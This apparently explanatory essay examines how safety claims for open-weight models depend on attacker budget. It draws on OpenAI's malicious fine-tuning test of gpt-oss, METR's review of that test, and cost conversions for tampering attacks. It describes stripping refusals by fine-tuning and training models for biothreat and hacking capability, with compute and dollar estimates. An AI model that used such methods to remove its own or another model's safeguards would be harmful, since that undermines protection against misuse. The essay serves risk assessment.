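# How Much Attacker Effort an Open-Weight Model's Safety Claim Must Withstand

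## What an inability claim for a released model says

A large language model's weights, or parameters, are the many numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. People can then run the model on their own machines, change it and share the changed version, and the developer cannot recall the copies. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, Meta and OpenAI have released open-weight models. A developer who wants to show that such a release is safe has to account for what other people might turn the model into, which depends on how much effort they put in.

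A modifier is anyone who changes a released model or builds tools around it, whether or not they mean harm. Modifiers mainly use fine-tuning and scaffolding. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks, and it can change both what a model is willing to do and what it is able to do. Scaffolding leaves the weights unchanged and adds software around the model, for example to give it a web browser, repeated attempts at a problem, or help from other models. Both are forms of elicitation, which is any method of getting a model to show the most it can do. Developers also use elicitation when they test a model before release. If a modifier later elicits more capability than the developer did, the developer's measurement was too low.

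A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The car industry, healthcare and high-rise building have since adopted them. Building a safety case involves splitting one broad claim into narrower and narrower ones until a test or a document can support each.

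### Why refusals and filters drop out

A company that serves a model from its own computers can filter inputs and outputs, watch for abuse, close accounts, and train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Publishing the weights removes most of these safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone running the model can trivially disable the filters, which are separate programs. The developer also cannot correct a mistake later. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month.

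Refusal training is stored in the weights, so it remains after download, but fine-tuning removes it easily. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, already hosts thousands of versions of advanced open-weight models with the guardrails deliberately removed. Developers accept that refusals can be removed. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a 2026 post about the company's own Inkling models, rules out refusals as a durable safeguard for an open release. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can at most hope to make this onerous.

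Without its safeguards, a released model is limited only by what it is unable to do. Suppose two models both score zero on a test of hacking skill, one because it refuses every question and the other because it gets every question wrong. If someone then trains the refusals out of both, only the first starts answering correctly. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) use the term "safety gap" for the difference between a model's dangerous capabilities with and without its safeguards, and they published a toolkit for estimating it.

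An inability claim must hold after the model's safeguards are stripped and after further training, since a modifier can also teach the stripped model things it never knew. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, therefore want developers to assess what a well-resourced actor could extract from the weights through fine-tuning, regardless of how the model behaves as released. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends the same for any worst-case assessment.

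### Where the inability argument comes from

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sorted the safety arguments a developer can make into four kinds. In their analogy, a diamond is safe from a robber if the robber is an infant who cannot walk yet (inability), is in jail (control), or does not steal (trustworthiness), or if the head of the security service vouches for the diamond's safety (deference). They expected developers to rely on these arguments in that order as models grow stronger. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise says inability can be the main argument only for a limited time, because capable enough systems will eventually cross the dangerous thresholds.

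Open weights block that progression. Anyone who downloads the model can remove the controls around it and train it to stop behaving well. An adviser's assurance that the model is safe is only as reliable as the adviser's guess about what strangers will do with it. That leaves the argument that the model is incapable of causing harm, but other people can now train it to become more capable. The argument therefore depends on how long that training takes and how much it costs.

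In Clymer and colleagues' version, a red team (people whose job is to attack the system) lists the ways an unrestricted model could lead to catastrophe. The team then designs safer stand-in tasks, chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the plans, fine-tunes the model on those tasks and checks that it still fails. The developer must also show two things that are harder to support: that the model will stay incapable however people modify it during deployment, and that the red team is about as good as real attackers at finding strategies. One way to support these claims is to watch for progress, in scaffolding for instance, and withdraw the model if it becomes dangerous. The other is to show a margin of safety, meaning that the model starts out far below the dangerous level. Withdrawal works only while the weights are secure, as Clymer and colleagues note, so an open release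 must rely almost entirely on the margin of safety.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) turns this outline into a worked template for hacking risks. It defines inability as lacking a capability "even absent any safeguards", and it describes each risk by its attacker, type of attack and target. In the main example, the developer argues that the model cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting flaws in critical national infrastructure. The evidence comes from capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must find a string hidden in a computer system.

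The template already matches the evaluator's effort to the attacker's. Light elicitation may be enough for an unsophisticated attacker, while a sophisticated one requires the best known prompting, tools and fine-tuning. One way the argument could fail, according to Goemans and colleagues, is that a state may have better training data than the evaluators, such as a private collection of software vulnerabilities. They suggest setting the thresholds conservatively to address this. Another part of the template relies on an emergency protocol for taking the model offline. Since nobody can do that with an open model, they expect its safety case to need more foresight.

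The UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* says that anyone who uses capability tests to show that a system is safe is implicitly making an inability argument. It adds that confidence in the argument should fall as test results approach the threshold. Feakins and colleagues are more critical of AI safety cases in general, which they argue rely too heavily on tests at the moment of deployment. They argue that aircraft, by contrast, are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development. This objection is stronger for open-weight models because the developer has little control over the monitoring and corrections that are part of a safety case after release.

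### The claim in full

Neither Clymer and colleagues nor Goemans and colleagues put the modifier's effort into the claim itself as a stated quantity. With it included, the claim reads:

> No modification costing at most B and available before date T brings the model above threshold H in domain D, except with probability e.

In symbols, let θ be the released weights and M(B, T) the set of modifications, scaffolding included, that someone could make with budget B using methods available before T. Let c_D(m(θ)) be the model's capability in domain D after modification m. The claim is then

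Pr[ max c_D(m(θ)) > H ] ≤ e, with the maximum taken over every m in M(B, T).

The maximum makes the claim demanding. A single modification that works refutes it, and any number of failures only makes it more likely.

Two papers define narrower claims. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) calls resistance strong if harmfulness stays below a set threshold for any number of training steps, and weak if it stays below that threshold up to some maximum number of steps. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) defines a guarantee as a lower bound on the number of training updates that the fastest attack in a stated family needs. The bound may no longer hold if a faster attack is added to the family.

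Unless the claim states B, a reader cannot tell which modifiers it covers. A team that fine-tuned for an afternoon and a team that spent a million dollars could both report that the model stayed safe under adversarial fine-tuning, but the first team's result would not establish that the model resists the second team's budget. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, finds that assessments of misuse risk routinely leave the assumed adversary implicit. This omission is worse for open weights because, as Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Few Steps Further*, the developer commits to a defence before release, and the attacker then looks at the weights and decides how long to train.

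The claim includes a date, T, because methods improve and the cost of a given modification falls after release. Without a date, the claim would have to cover every technique, dataset and cheap chip that anyone ever produces. Clymer and colleagues tie their safety cases to a deployment window, after which regulators would reassess. A downloaded model's deployment has no end, so T can only mark the date up to which the developer vouches for the model. Copies stay in use after the claim has lapsed.

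Without H, the developer can call any result acceptable after seeing it. The step from non-expert to apprentice in Goemans and colleagues' template can serve as a rough H, provided the evaluators know how people at both levels score on the same tasks. D prevents the developer from using evidence about one field to support a claim about another. A model with no useful knowledge of pathogens may be good at finding software flaws, and a modifier might need different budgets to make it dangerous in each field.

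The case for e is more contested. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their claims are binary, which treats each one as certain once supported, and suggest attaching probabilities. They also chose a qualitative threshold for acceptable risk because, they said, nobody can yet reliably evaluate a numerical one. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe. Leaving e out implies that there is no doubt. An invented decimal would be worse than no number, but a developer can still say whether the doubt is closer to one in ten or one in a thousand.

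In the full claim, e covers all the permitted modifications together. This matters because if each serious attempt at a dangerous modification had a one in a thousand chance of success, and a thousand groups tried independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

### Two budgets that empty the claim

If B is zero, the claim covers only people who use the model exactly as they downloaded it and gives no assurance about people who modify it. The claim may well be true, and a model with good refusal training might pass easily.

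If B is unlimited, the claim is false for every model, even GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that Clymer and colleagues give as an example of one unlikely to cause a catastrophe. An attacker with unlimited resources can ignore the released weights and train a dangerous model from scratch. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* excludes this case by assuming that the attacker cannot afford to train from scratch, and leaves attackers who can afford it to be dealt with through controls on computing power. The cost of training from scratch is therefore an upper limit on any useful B.

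### What goes into the budget

B has five parts: compute, data, expertise, tooling and time. Compute is the chips and electricity that a model uses in training and running, and tooling is the software and equipment that somebody else has already built. Some parts can substitute for others. Good tooling makes up for mediocre expertise, and an expert attacker wastes less compute, but extra compute won't help an attacker who has the wrong data. A developer who reports only compute leaves out the other four parts.

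Zhang's list of attacker attributes overlaps with this one but has no separate entry for data. The attributes are technical sophistication, prior domain knowledge, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, financial capacity and time horizon. The first two are both kinds of expertise, and separating them is useful because someone can be very good at training models and know no biology.

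The car comparison fails in one important way because a modified model costs almost nothing to copy. Tse and colleagues distinguish four tiers of actor: ordinary users who rely on other people's tools, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and well-resourced actors whose means are comparable to a developer's. They emphasize how the tiers interact more than any single tier. A professional team can strip a model's safeguards once and publish the result, and ordinary users can then download it. The relevant B is therefore what the most capable actor willing to share the result would spend, even though the eventual user may spend almost nothing.

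### Claims that developers have published

No developer appears to have published a full, structured safety case for an open-weight release. The closest precedents are tests. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reported an attempt to fine-tune gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

Thinking Machines' post on Inkling is probably the nearest thing to a safety case from 2026. It concludes that releasing the weights was "not likely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models already pose". This gives a rough e in words. The main domains are cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Because the threshold is relative, the claim is about marginal risk, not inability, and could be true of a quite dangerous model if equally dangerous ones were already available to download.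 The post does not specify B or T. The company fine-tuned versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests and found no new help for an attacker, but the post gives no figure for the compute, data, people or time involved. Training a model to comply mostly removes refusals, so it is a weaker test than OpenAI's, which trained for skill in the dangerous domain.

Chinese developers have changed their release procedures. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI, report that vetted security partners examined the company's GLM-5.3 in controlled settings before the full weights came out. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek published a policy on 3 December 2026 that requires separate approvals for offering a model as a hosted service and for releasing its weights.

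## The seven-figure budget OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss

OpenAI's test of gpt-oss is the most explicit public attempt to put a figure on B. The company released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025. In July its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said more safety tests were needed first, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*. OpenAI released the models with a paper on what it calls malicious fine-tuning (MFT). Eric Wallace, Olivia Watkins, Miles Wang and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in dangerous areas of biology and cybersecurity, and measured the result. They kept the retrained versions private. Earlier open releases had reported how often the model refused unsafe prompts, which amounts to testing a B of zero.

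The researchers tested whether someone modifying the model could raise it to "High" capability, a level in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks. In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful help towards creating known biological threats. OpenAI's policy is not to deploy a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. Few safeguards survive the publication of weights, so a High result would have made the release very hard to defend. OpenAI did not test the model's ability to speed up AI research, which the policy also tracks, because gpt-oss was far from High there and a little extra fine-tuning seemed unlikely to change this.

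### The assumed attacker

OpenAI assumed an attacker who has technical expertise, knows machine learning, can collect data in the dangerous field and has a large compute budget, "e.g., 7 figures USD in GPU hours" (GPUs are the chips used to train models). The attacker also has strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by having it attempt tasks and reinforcing whatever earns a reward. This attacker can do substantial further training on the released weights but lacks the expertise and compute to build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

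OpenAI's assumed budget covers compute, data, expertise and tooling, but only compute has a number. It omits time, the fifth part of B, so the attacker might have a month or two years. The number is loose, since seven figures means anything from $1 million to just under $10 million, and it is only an example. The paper does not report how much compute OpenAI's own fine-tuning runs used. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which describes the models and their safety tests, flags cost estimates for later follow-up.

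The top of the range is also hard to reconcile with the assumption that the attacker can't train a model from scratch. According to its model card, gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours to train on Nvidia's H100 chips. At any price between about 48 cents and $4.76 an hour, that would cost seven figures. Some attackers within the assumed range could apparently pay for a run of that size, but they would also need the data, the expertise and the money for any failed experiments that came first. The assumption seems to depend more on the attacker's limited expertise than on their budget.

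OpenAI probably gave its simulated attacker better tools than a real one would have had. The researchers used the company's most effective internal reinforcement learning methods and the same training software it uses for its own reasoning models. They also note that assembling some of the biology data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have. Since the High threshold concerns help to novices, the test in effect assumes that a skilled person modifies the model for an unskilled user.

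Skills in biology and hacking have legitimate uses, and OpenAI acknowledges that someone who fine-tunes a model for ordinary science or security work could unintentionally make it more dangerous.

### Biology: gains from compliance and browsing

OpenAI first removed the model's refusals through an extra stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests. Refusal rates fell to nearly 0%, while the model kept its general capabilities.

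To improve the model's biology skills, the researchers trained it to use a web browser better, because earlier OpenAI models had scored much higher on biology tests when they had one. They also trained it on specialist material from public, in-house and machine-generated sources. Some of this material targeted finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the skill in which the model trailed human experts most.

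They then compared it with OpenAI's closed model o3 and the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3. The table gives the results on the four main tests.

| Test | What the model must do | Expert score | gpt-oss-120b after fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts, below o3, within noise of all three open rivals |
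| Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on know-how that rarely reaches print | 80% | Below the experts, one point above o3, comparable to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Find the error in a published lab protocol | 54% | Below the experts and o3, slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find the error in an unpublished protocol | 36.4% | Below the experts and o3, clearly above the open rivals |

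The expert scores were calculated in different ways. On Tacit Knowledge, 80% is the score of the answers that most experts chose. The 80th percentile of individual experts was 63%, and every model beat it. For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI had scientists write out 52 protocols that they had used in the lab and that were not available online. The 36.4% is the 80th percentile of scores from twelve experts with doctorates who took the test.

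The largest gain was on the long written answers, where the released model had scored zero because it refused, so much of that gain came from a new willingness to answer. OpenAI attributes most of the overall improvement in biology to the removal of refusals and to the browser. If that is right, someone with a budget well below seven figures could have obtained a good part of the improvement. Only the specialist training needed scarce data and expertise, and even with it the model did worse than the experts at debugging protocols. Taking the most common answer from several copies of the model did not help either.

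SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, ran four more tests. On average the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3, and it beat DeepSeek R1 with a browser by three to five points. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 appeared too late for this comparison. SecureBio also had people probe the model by hand, and overall it rated the model below o3 in reliability and depth, according to OpenAI's model card.

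The argument rests mainly on these comparisons with o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, so a model weaker than o3 should be below High as well. In biology, though, the margin is small. METR (2025), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, describes o3 as close to the High threshold. o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology evaluations, all except ProtocolQA. In July 2025, shortly before the gpt-oss release, OpenAI had begun treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. A model that roughly matches o3 on outside tests falls short of the margin of safety that Clymer and colleagues ask for.

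OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the High threshold in biology or cybersecurity.

### Cybersecurity: little change

For the cyber version, the researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, mostly at high-school and college level. They gave the model a terminal with standard security tools and a web browser, but blocked sites that contained solutions. They held back the professional-level challenges for the final test.

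The score on those rose by less than the margin of error. According to OpenAI's model card, it was three percentage points below o3's. OpenAI ran no cyber comparison with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen 3, so its statements about the existing open-weight frontier apply only to biology.

A harder test used five cyber ranges, emulated networks where the model has to chain several steps to reach a goal. OpenAI rated four of them easy and one medium, and expected a human professional to solve all five. Every model it tested, including o3, scored 0% without hints. The paper implies that some attempts succeeded with hints, while the model card reports that none did. OpenAI treats failure on this test as strong evidence that a model lacks skills it would need to carry out attacks by itself, which seems reasonable for mid-2025. But when every model scores zero before and after fine-tuning, the test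 cannot show whether the training brought the model closer to success, or how much more training it would have taken.

Removing refusals and adding browsing, the two sources of improvement in biology, did not help on the cyber tests. The original gpt-oss never refused on these tests. The fine-tuned model did not try the browser in 74% of attempts, and browsing turned up something helpful in only 4%. Most failures came from misjudging time limits, making errors with tools, or abandoning promising approaches too early, and had little to do with hacking knowledge. Since gpt-oss had already been trained extensively on long tasks with tools, OpenAI was not surprised that a few hundred hacking exercises added little. If this explanation is right, the cyber result holds only as long as general skill at long tasks remains expensive to add.

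The researchers also trained the model to imitate successful attempts by a stronger internal model, and had it propose several next steps and pick the best. No method added more than four percentage points. Retrying was inefficient too. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set at least once.

### Errors in both directions

OpenAI lists several reasons its test may have missed the model's maximum capability. The training data was small and had gaps. For example, it included plenty of cryptography puzzles but no real-world zero-days, which are software flaws the maker does not yet know about. The scaffolding was just a browser or a terminal, although other researchers had got better results from systems that track progress and delegate work to helper agents.

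The researchers also did no additional pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns most of its knowledge from huge amounts of text. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's pretraining data, and a modifier might try to put it back. OpenAI had also roughly halved several biology datasets, yet gpt-oss performed about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model trained without that reduction. The researchers take this as a sign that extra biology pretraining may bring no quick gains. But the comparison involves data that OpenAI only reduced, so it is weak evidence about the effect of restoring the documents it filtered out. OpenAI still lists added pretraining as a possible source of further gains.

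An attacker with several million dollars and the ability to collect specialist data could fix at least the first two shortcomings by gathering more data and building better tools. The test therefore probably did not find the most dangerous modification that the stated budget could buy. In the notation of the full claim, OpenAI used very good training software to sample M(B, T) and took the best result as an estimate of the maximum.

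The comparison with open-weight rivals, by contrast, probably overstates gpt-oss's lead. OpenAI lacked the capacity to fine-tune DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 in the same way, and it mostly tested them without a browser. A modifier could presumably have raised their scores too. This strengthens OpenAI's conclusion that the release added little to existing biological risk. But OpenAI also warned that a series of releases, each only slightly ahead of the last, could still reach High capability.

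All of these comparisons are noisy. Some confidence intervals span several percentage points, especially on the cyber tests. Most of the evaluations also use harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks.

### METR's review of the method

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method before release. METR based its review on an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial run of the method on o4-mini. It did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. METR published its account in October 2025.

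OpenAI accepted recommendations only if it could carry them out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. That rule is sensible for a company with a launch date, but it excluded improvements that would take months, and a real attacker has no such deadline. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review and approve its post. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper, saying the draft was confidential. METR says its conclusions did not change.

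METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17. METR's table adds up to eight, perhaps because METR did not count a request that OpenAI only partly met. OpenAI's model card reports action on 11 of the 22 recommendations from all outside reviewers, including nine of the 12 that reviewers considered most urgent.

Some of the changes affected the results. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated how well models did, so OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version. It also added training data closer to that test and separated failures caused by refusal from failures caused by lack of skill. It declined a recommendation to let the model choose the best of several attempts in every evaluation, saying it had partly tried this already and expected limited gains.

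One of METR's urgent requests was that OpenAI state what compute, machine-learning expertise and access to data it assumed "low-resource actors" would have. METR points to the paper's description of the attacker as the response, so the seven-figure budget may be public partly because a reviewer asked for it. But an attacker with millions of dollars for GPUs, strong training infrastructure and specialist data is low-resource only compared with a company like OpenAI. The paper gives no separate budget for a smaller attacker, such as a graduate student with a few thousand dollars.

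METR got less from OpenAI on the threshold. It asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High and a justification of them. OpenAI replied that it decides through a holistic process that considers evaluation results, threat models and available safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not disclose the thresholds, the reasoning behind them, how it had registered them or when it had set them. Outsiders therefore cannot check that OpenAI set the thresholds before it saw the scores.

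METR also describes a case that its instructions left out, in which a biology start-up heavily retrains gpt-oss for its own research and publishes the new weights, and other people then build on them. The start-up may have more resources than OpenAI's assumed attacker, so the test does not cover this case. This gap is uncomfortable because OpenAI acknowledges in its own paper that harmless fine-tuning can raise dangerous capability.

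### Conclusions that depend on the budget

An attacker with a larger budget than OpenAI assumed can also remove the model's refusals and improve its performance with a browser, so the biology improvements in OpenAI's test are a minimum for such an attacker. The test's failures don't show that a better-funded attacker would fail too. The finding that gpt-oss-120b stayed below High holds at most for someone with a seven-figure compute budget who relies mainly on reinforcement learning and has the methods of mid-2025. Even for that person it is an estimate, because the datasets were small and the tools were simple.

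The same limit applies to some of the general lessons. Cyber fine-tuning added little with 264 challenges, but it might add more with far larger and more realistic training sets. Choosing among several next steps barely helped this model, though a model that judges its own work better might benefit more. The comparison with open-weight rivals includes no attacker budget for the rivals, and it describes the models available in the summer of 2025.

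OpenAI named the domains and gave an approximate B, but kept the scores behind H private. It gave neither a date T after which the finding would lapse nor a probability e that the finding was wrong, but it called its estimates noisy and described the marginal risk as small.

The scores are now out of date. On 1 September 2026, about a year after every model had scored zero on the unaided cyber ranges, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's new model, Astra, had reached Critical, the level above High, in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. A score below o3's therefore no longer indicates performance near the frontier. Anyone modifying the unchanged gpt-oss weights can also get more help now. OpenAI's researchers used o3 to create some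 of their biology training data, and a modifier in late 2026 can use much stronger models.

OpenAI does not appear to have repeated the test for a later open release. In October 2025 it published gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models fine-tuned from gpt-oss to label content according to a written policy. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) states that the earlier worst-case estimate applies to these models too, because their training added no biology or cybersecurity data. This is fairly persuasive, since an attacker could start from the original gpt-oss anyway. But the estimate dates from August, and the report does not address whether attackers' methods had improved since then.

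In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small model that finds names, addresses and other personal details in text. Its model card (OpenAI, 2026) does not list malicious fine-tuning among the evaluations. Privacy Filter has 1.5 billion parameters and outputs only labels, so an attacker could do much less by modifying it than by modifying gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI's list of releases from July to early November 2026 contains no open-weight model.

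## Converting training steps into compute and money

OpenAI described its attacker's compute in dollars. Most academic studies of tampering count examples or training steps, so readers have to convert those counts into dollars to tell whether an attack represents a $100 budget or a $1 million one. The conversion is mostly multiplication, but it relies on assumptions about the model, the chips and the rental market, and one wrong assumption can change the result by a factor of ten or more.

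### One attack in seven units

Fine-tuning processes text in batches and updates the model's weights after each batch. Each update is one step. An example is one item of text, such as a question with its answer or a slice of a scientific paper. Language models process text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A GPU hour is one chip occupied for an hour, however much computation it does.

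*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes one attack in enough detail to express it in all the usual units. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data with text related to biological threats removed, and the attack was an attempt to teach the models the missing material.

| Unit | Size of the attack | What the unit leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Examples | 80,000, each used twice | Length of the examples, size of the model |
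| Steps | 10,000 | Amount of text in each step |
| Tokens | 305 million | Size of the model |
| FLOP | About 1.3 × 10^19 | How efficiently the chips ran |
| GPU hours | At most 34 per run | Type of chip |
| Dollars | About $100 at $3 an hour | Date and supplier |
| Share of pretraining compute | About 0.055% | Length of the pretraining |

Steps are the most misleading of these measures. Each fine-tuning step covered about 30,000 tokens, while each pretraining step of the same model covered 4.2 million, so all 10,000 fine-tuning steps processed as much text as 73 pretraining steps.

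The same problem affects comparisons between studies. O'Brien and colleagues listed the largest attacks in ten earlier papers and warned that differences in models, data and settings make them hard to compare. The attack by Łucki and colleagues ran for 3,000 steps, six times as many as the 500 in the attack by Tamirisa and colleagues. But Łucki's team updated the weights after every example, so its run covered 3,000 examples, while Tamirisa's covered up to 64,000. O'Brien and colleagues could not list OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss because OpenAI had not reported the number of examples, the batch size or the number of steps.

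Attack effort stated as a share of pretraining compute is easier to carry over to models of different sizes, and EU guidance uses such a share to decide when someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties. But the share depends heavily on how long the original training was. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, on about 15 trillion tokens instead of 550 billion, so the same attack on it would use 0.002% of pretraining compute.

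### From tokens to FLOP

The standard estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Each token passes forward through the model, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, takes about four more. (O'Brien and colleagues use the same rule, although their breakdown lists only two for the backward pass.)

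The attack takes about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP (6 × 6.9 billion parameters × 305 million tokens). By the same formula, pretraining on 550 billion tokens takes 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The parameter count and the factor of 6 cancel in the ratio, so the 0.055% is 305 million divided by 550 billion.

O'Brien and colleagues measured 8.32 × N × D FLOP in pretraining. To save memory, their software discarded intermediate results and recalculated them during the backward pass, which added roughly one forward pass of compute. They therefore report 3.14 × 10^22 FLOP for pretraining. Dividing the attack's 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP by that figure would give 0.04%, but this would mix two conventions for counting compute.

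For mixture-of-experts models, which include many of the largest open-weight releases, N should count only the parameters that are active for a given token. These models divide most of their parameters into blocks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. According to its model card, gpt-oss-120b has about 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active, so using the total would overstate the compute 23-fold. Fine-tuning it on 305 million tokens takes about 9 × 10^18 FLOP, less than the *Deep Ignorance* attack, even though gpt-oss-120b is 17 times as large as the model attacked there. The actual cost would probably be higher than the FLOP count implies, since chips sit idle while tokens move between experts.

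Reinforcement learning is a bigger problem for the rule, because the model has to write the attempts it learns from. If it writes G tokens and trains on D of them, the compute is roughly 2NG + 6ND. Writing takes more GPU time than this formula suggests, because the model writes one token at a time and the chips spend much of that time fetching weights from memory. If the chips reach 5% of their peak speed when writing and 40% when training, writing takes about 73% of the GPU hours, even if the model trains on every token it writes. The share grows if the developer discards most attempts, or if the model has to wait for a browser or some other tool. A reinforcement learning attack can therefore be very expensive even if it has few training steps.

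### From FLOP to dollars

Chips run below their advertised speed. In pretraining, O'Brien and colleagues averaged 558 trillion FLOP per second on each Nvidia H100, 56% of the peak, and one full run took 15,632 GPU hours.

They put the attack at about 17 hours on two H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory. That makes 34 GPU hours. But they ran four variants of the attack, and it isn't clear whether the 17 hours covered one or all four. We can't tell from chip utilization, because it would have been about 10% of peak for one variant or about 40% for all four, and both are believable for a small fine-tuning job. So 34 GPU hours is an upper limit for one run.

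At $3 an hour, roughly the H100 price in late 2026, 34 GPU hours cost $102. On 28 November the H100 rented for $2.95 an hour and the H200 for $6.88, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At the H200 price, the attack would cost about $234.

Prices for the same chip also vary widely. In mid-October, an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). One small provider charged $2.73 for an H100 and $3.62 for a variant of the H200 in October (Mills, *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri*, 2026). The big cloud companies charge much more. For a machine with eight H100s, Amazon charges $55.04 an hour, or $6.88 per chip, and Google charges $88.49, or $11.06 per chip (Laurent, *Cloud GPU Rental Prices*,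 2026).

At $3 per GPU hour, $1 million, the bottom of OpenAI's seven-figure range, buys about 330,000 GPU hours, enough for nearly ten thousand attacks like this one. At Google's list price, it buys about 90,000 hours. A reader given only a dollar budget can't tell which figure applies, so it is better for developers to report GPU hours on a named chip as well.

The same $1 million would pay for about 21 pretraining runs of the *Deep Ignorance* model, at roughly $47,000 each. An attacker with that budget has no reason to attack the filtered weights, because they could train an unfiltered model of the same quality from scratch (or download one for free). The upper limit on a useful B for a model this small is therefore tens of thousands of dollars. For gpt-oss-120b, at the same $3 an hour, the limit is about $6.3 million.

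An attacker with enough money may still be unable to rent enough chips. To spend $1 million in a month at $3 an hour, an attacker would have to run about 460 GPUs day and night. *The Great GPU Shortage* (SemiAnalysis, 2026) describes high prices and almost no availability in early 2026. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that GPU rents rose over the year while the price of using AI models fell. An attacker on a small budget could easily find two chips, but one who needs hundreds at once may have to wait, and the delay uses up the time part of B.

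### What a single run leaves out

The $100 covers one successful run with settings that are already known. A whole project can cost far more than a single run. O'Brien and colleagues' compute contract for pretraining came to $476,000, about ten times the estimate for a single run. Much of that spending was necessary because the study needed several models to compare. They do not report what they paid per hour.

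An attacker also has to pay to search for training settings that work. With bad settings, a run can crash, or the model can learn the new material but lose the ability to write coherent answers. Fifty trials at $100 each cost $5,000. Shorter trials cost less, but the settings that look best after an hour may not be best for a long run.

Staff can easily cost more than the chips. An engineer who costs $200,000 a year costs about $3,800 a week, as much as 38 runs of this attack. With a compute budget of $1 million, compute can cost more than staff, since four such engineers working for three months would add only $200,000.

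The attacker also needs to know which trial worked best. A multiple-choice test costs almost nothing because the model only has to read the questions and score the answers. To test whether a model can carry out a long hacking task, the attacker has to let it try, often many times. If each challenge takes hundreds of attempts, as OpenAI estimated for gpt-oss, testing the trial models could cost more than training them. In biology, the attacker might have to pay specialists to judge the answers.

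These costs fall mostly on the first attacker, since a second can copy the settings and pay for one run. But the relevant B is the first attacker's, and $100 greatly underestimates it.

### Memory and the minimum number of chips

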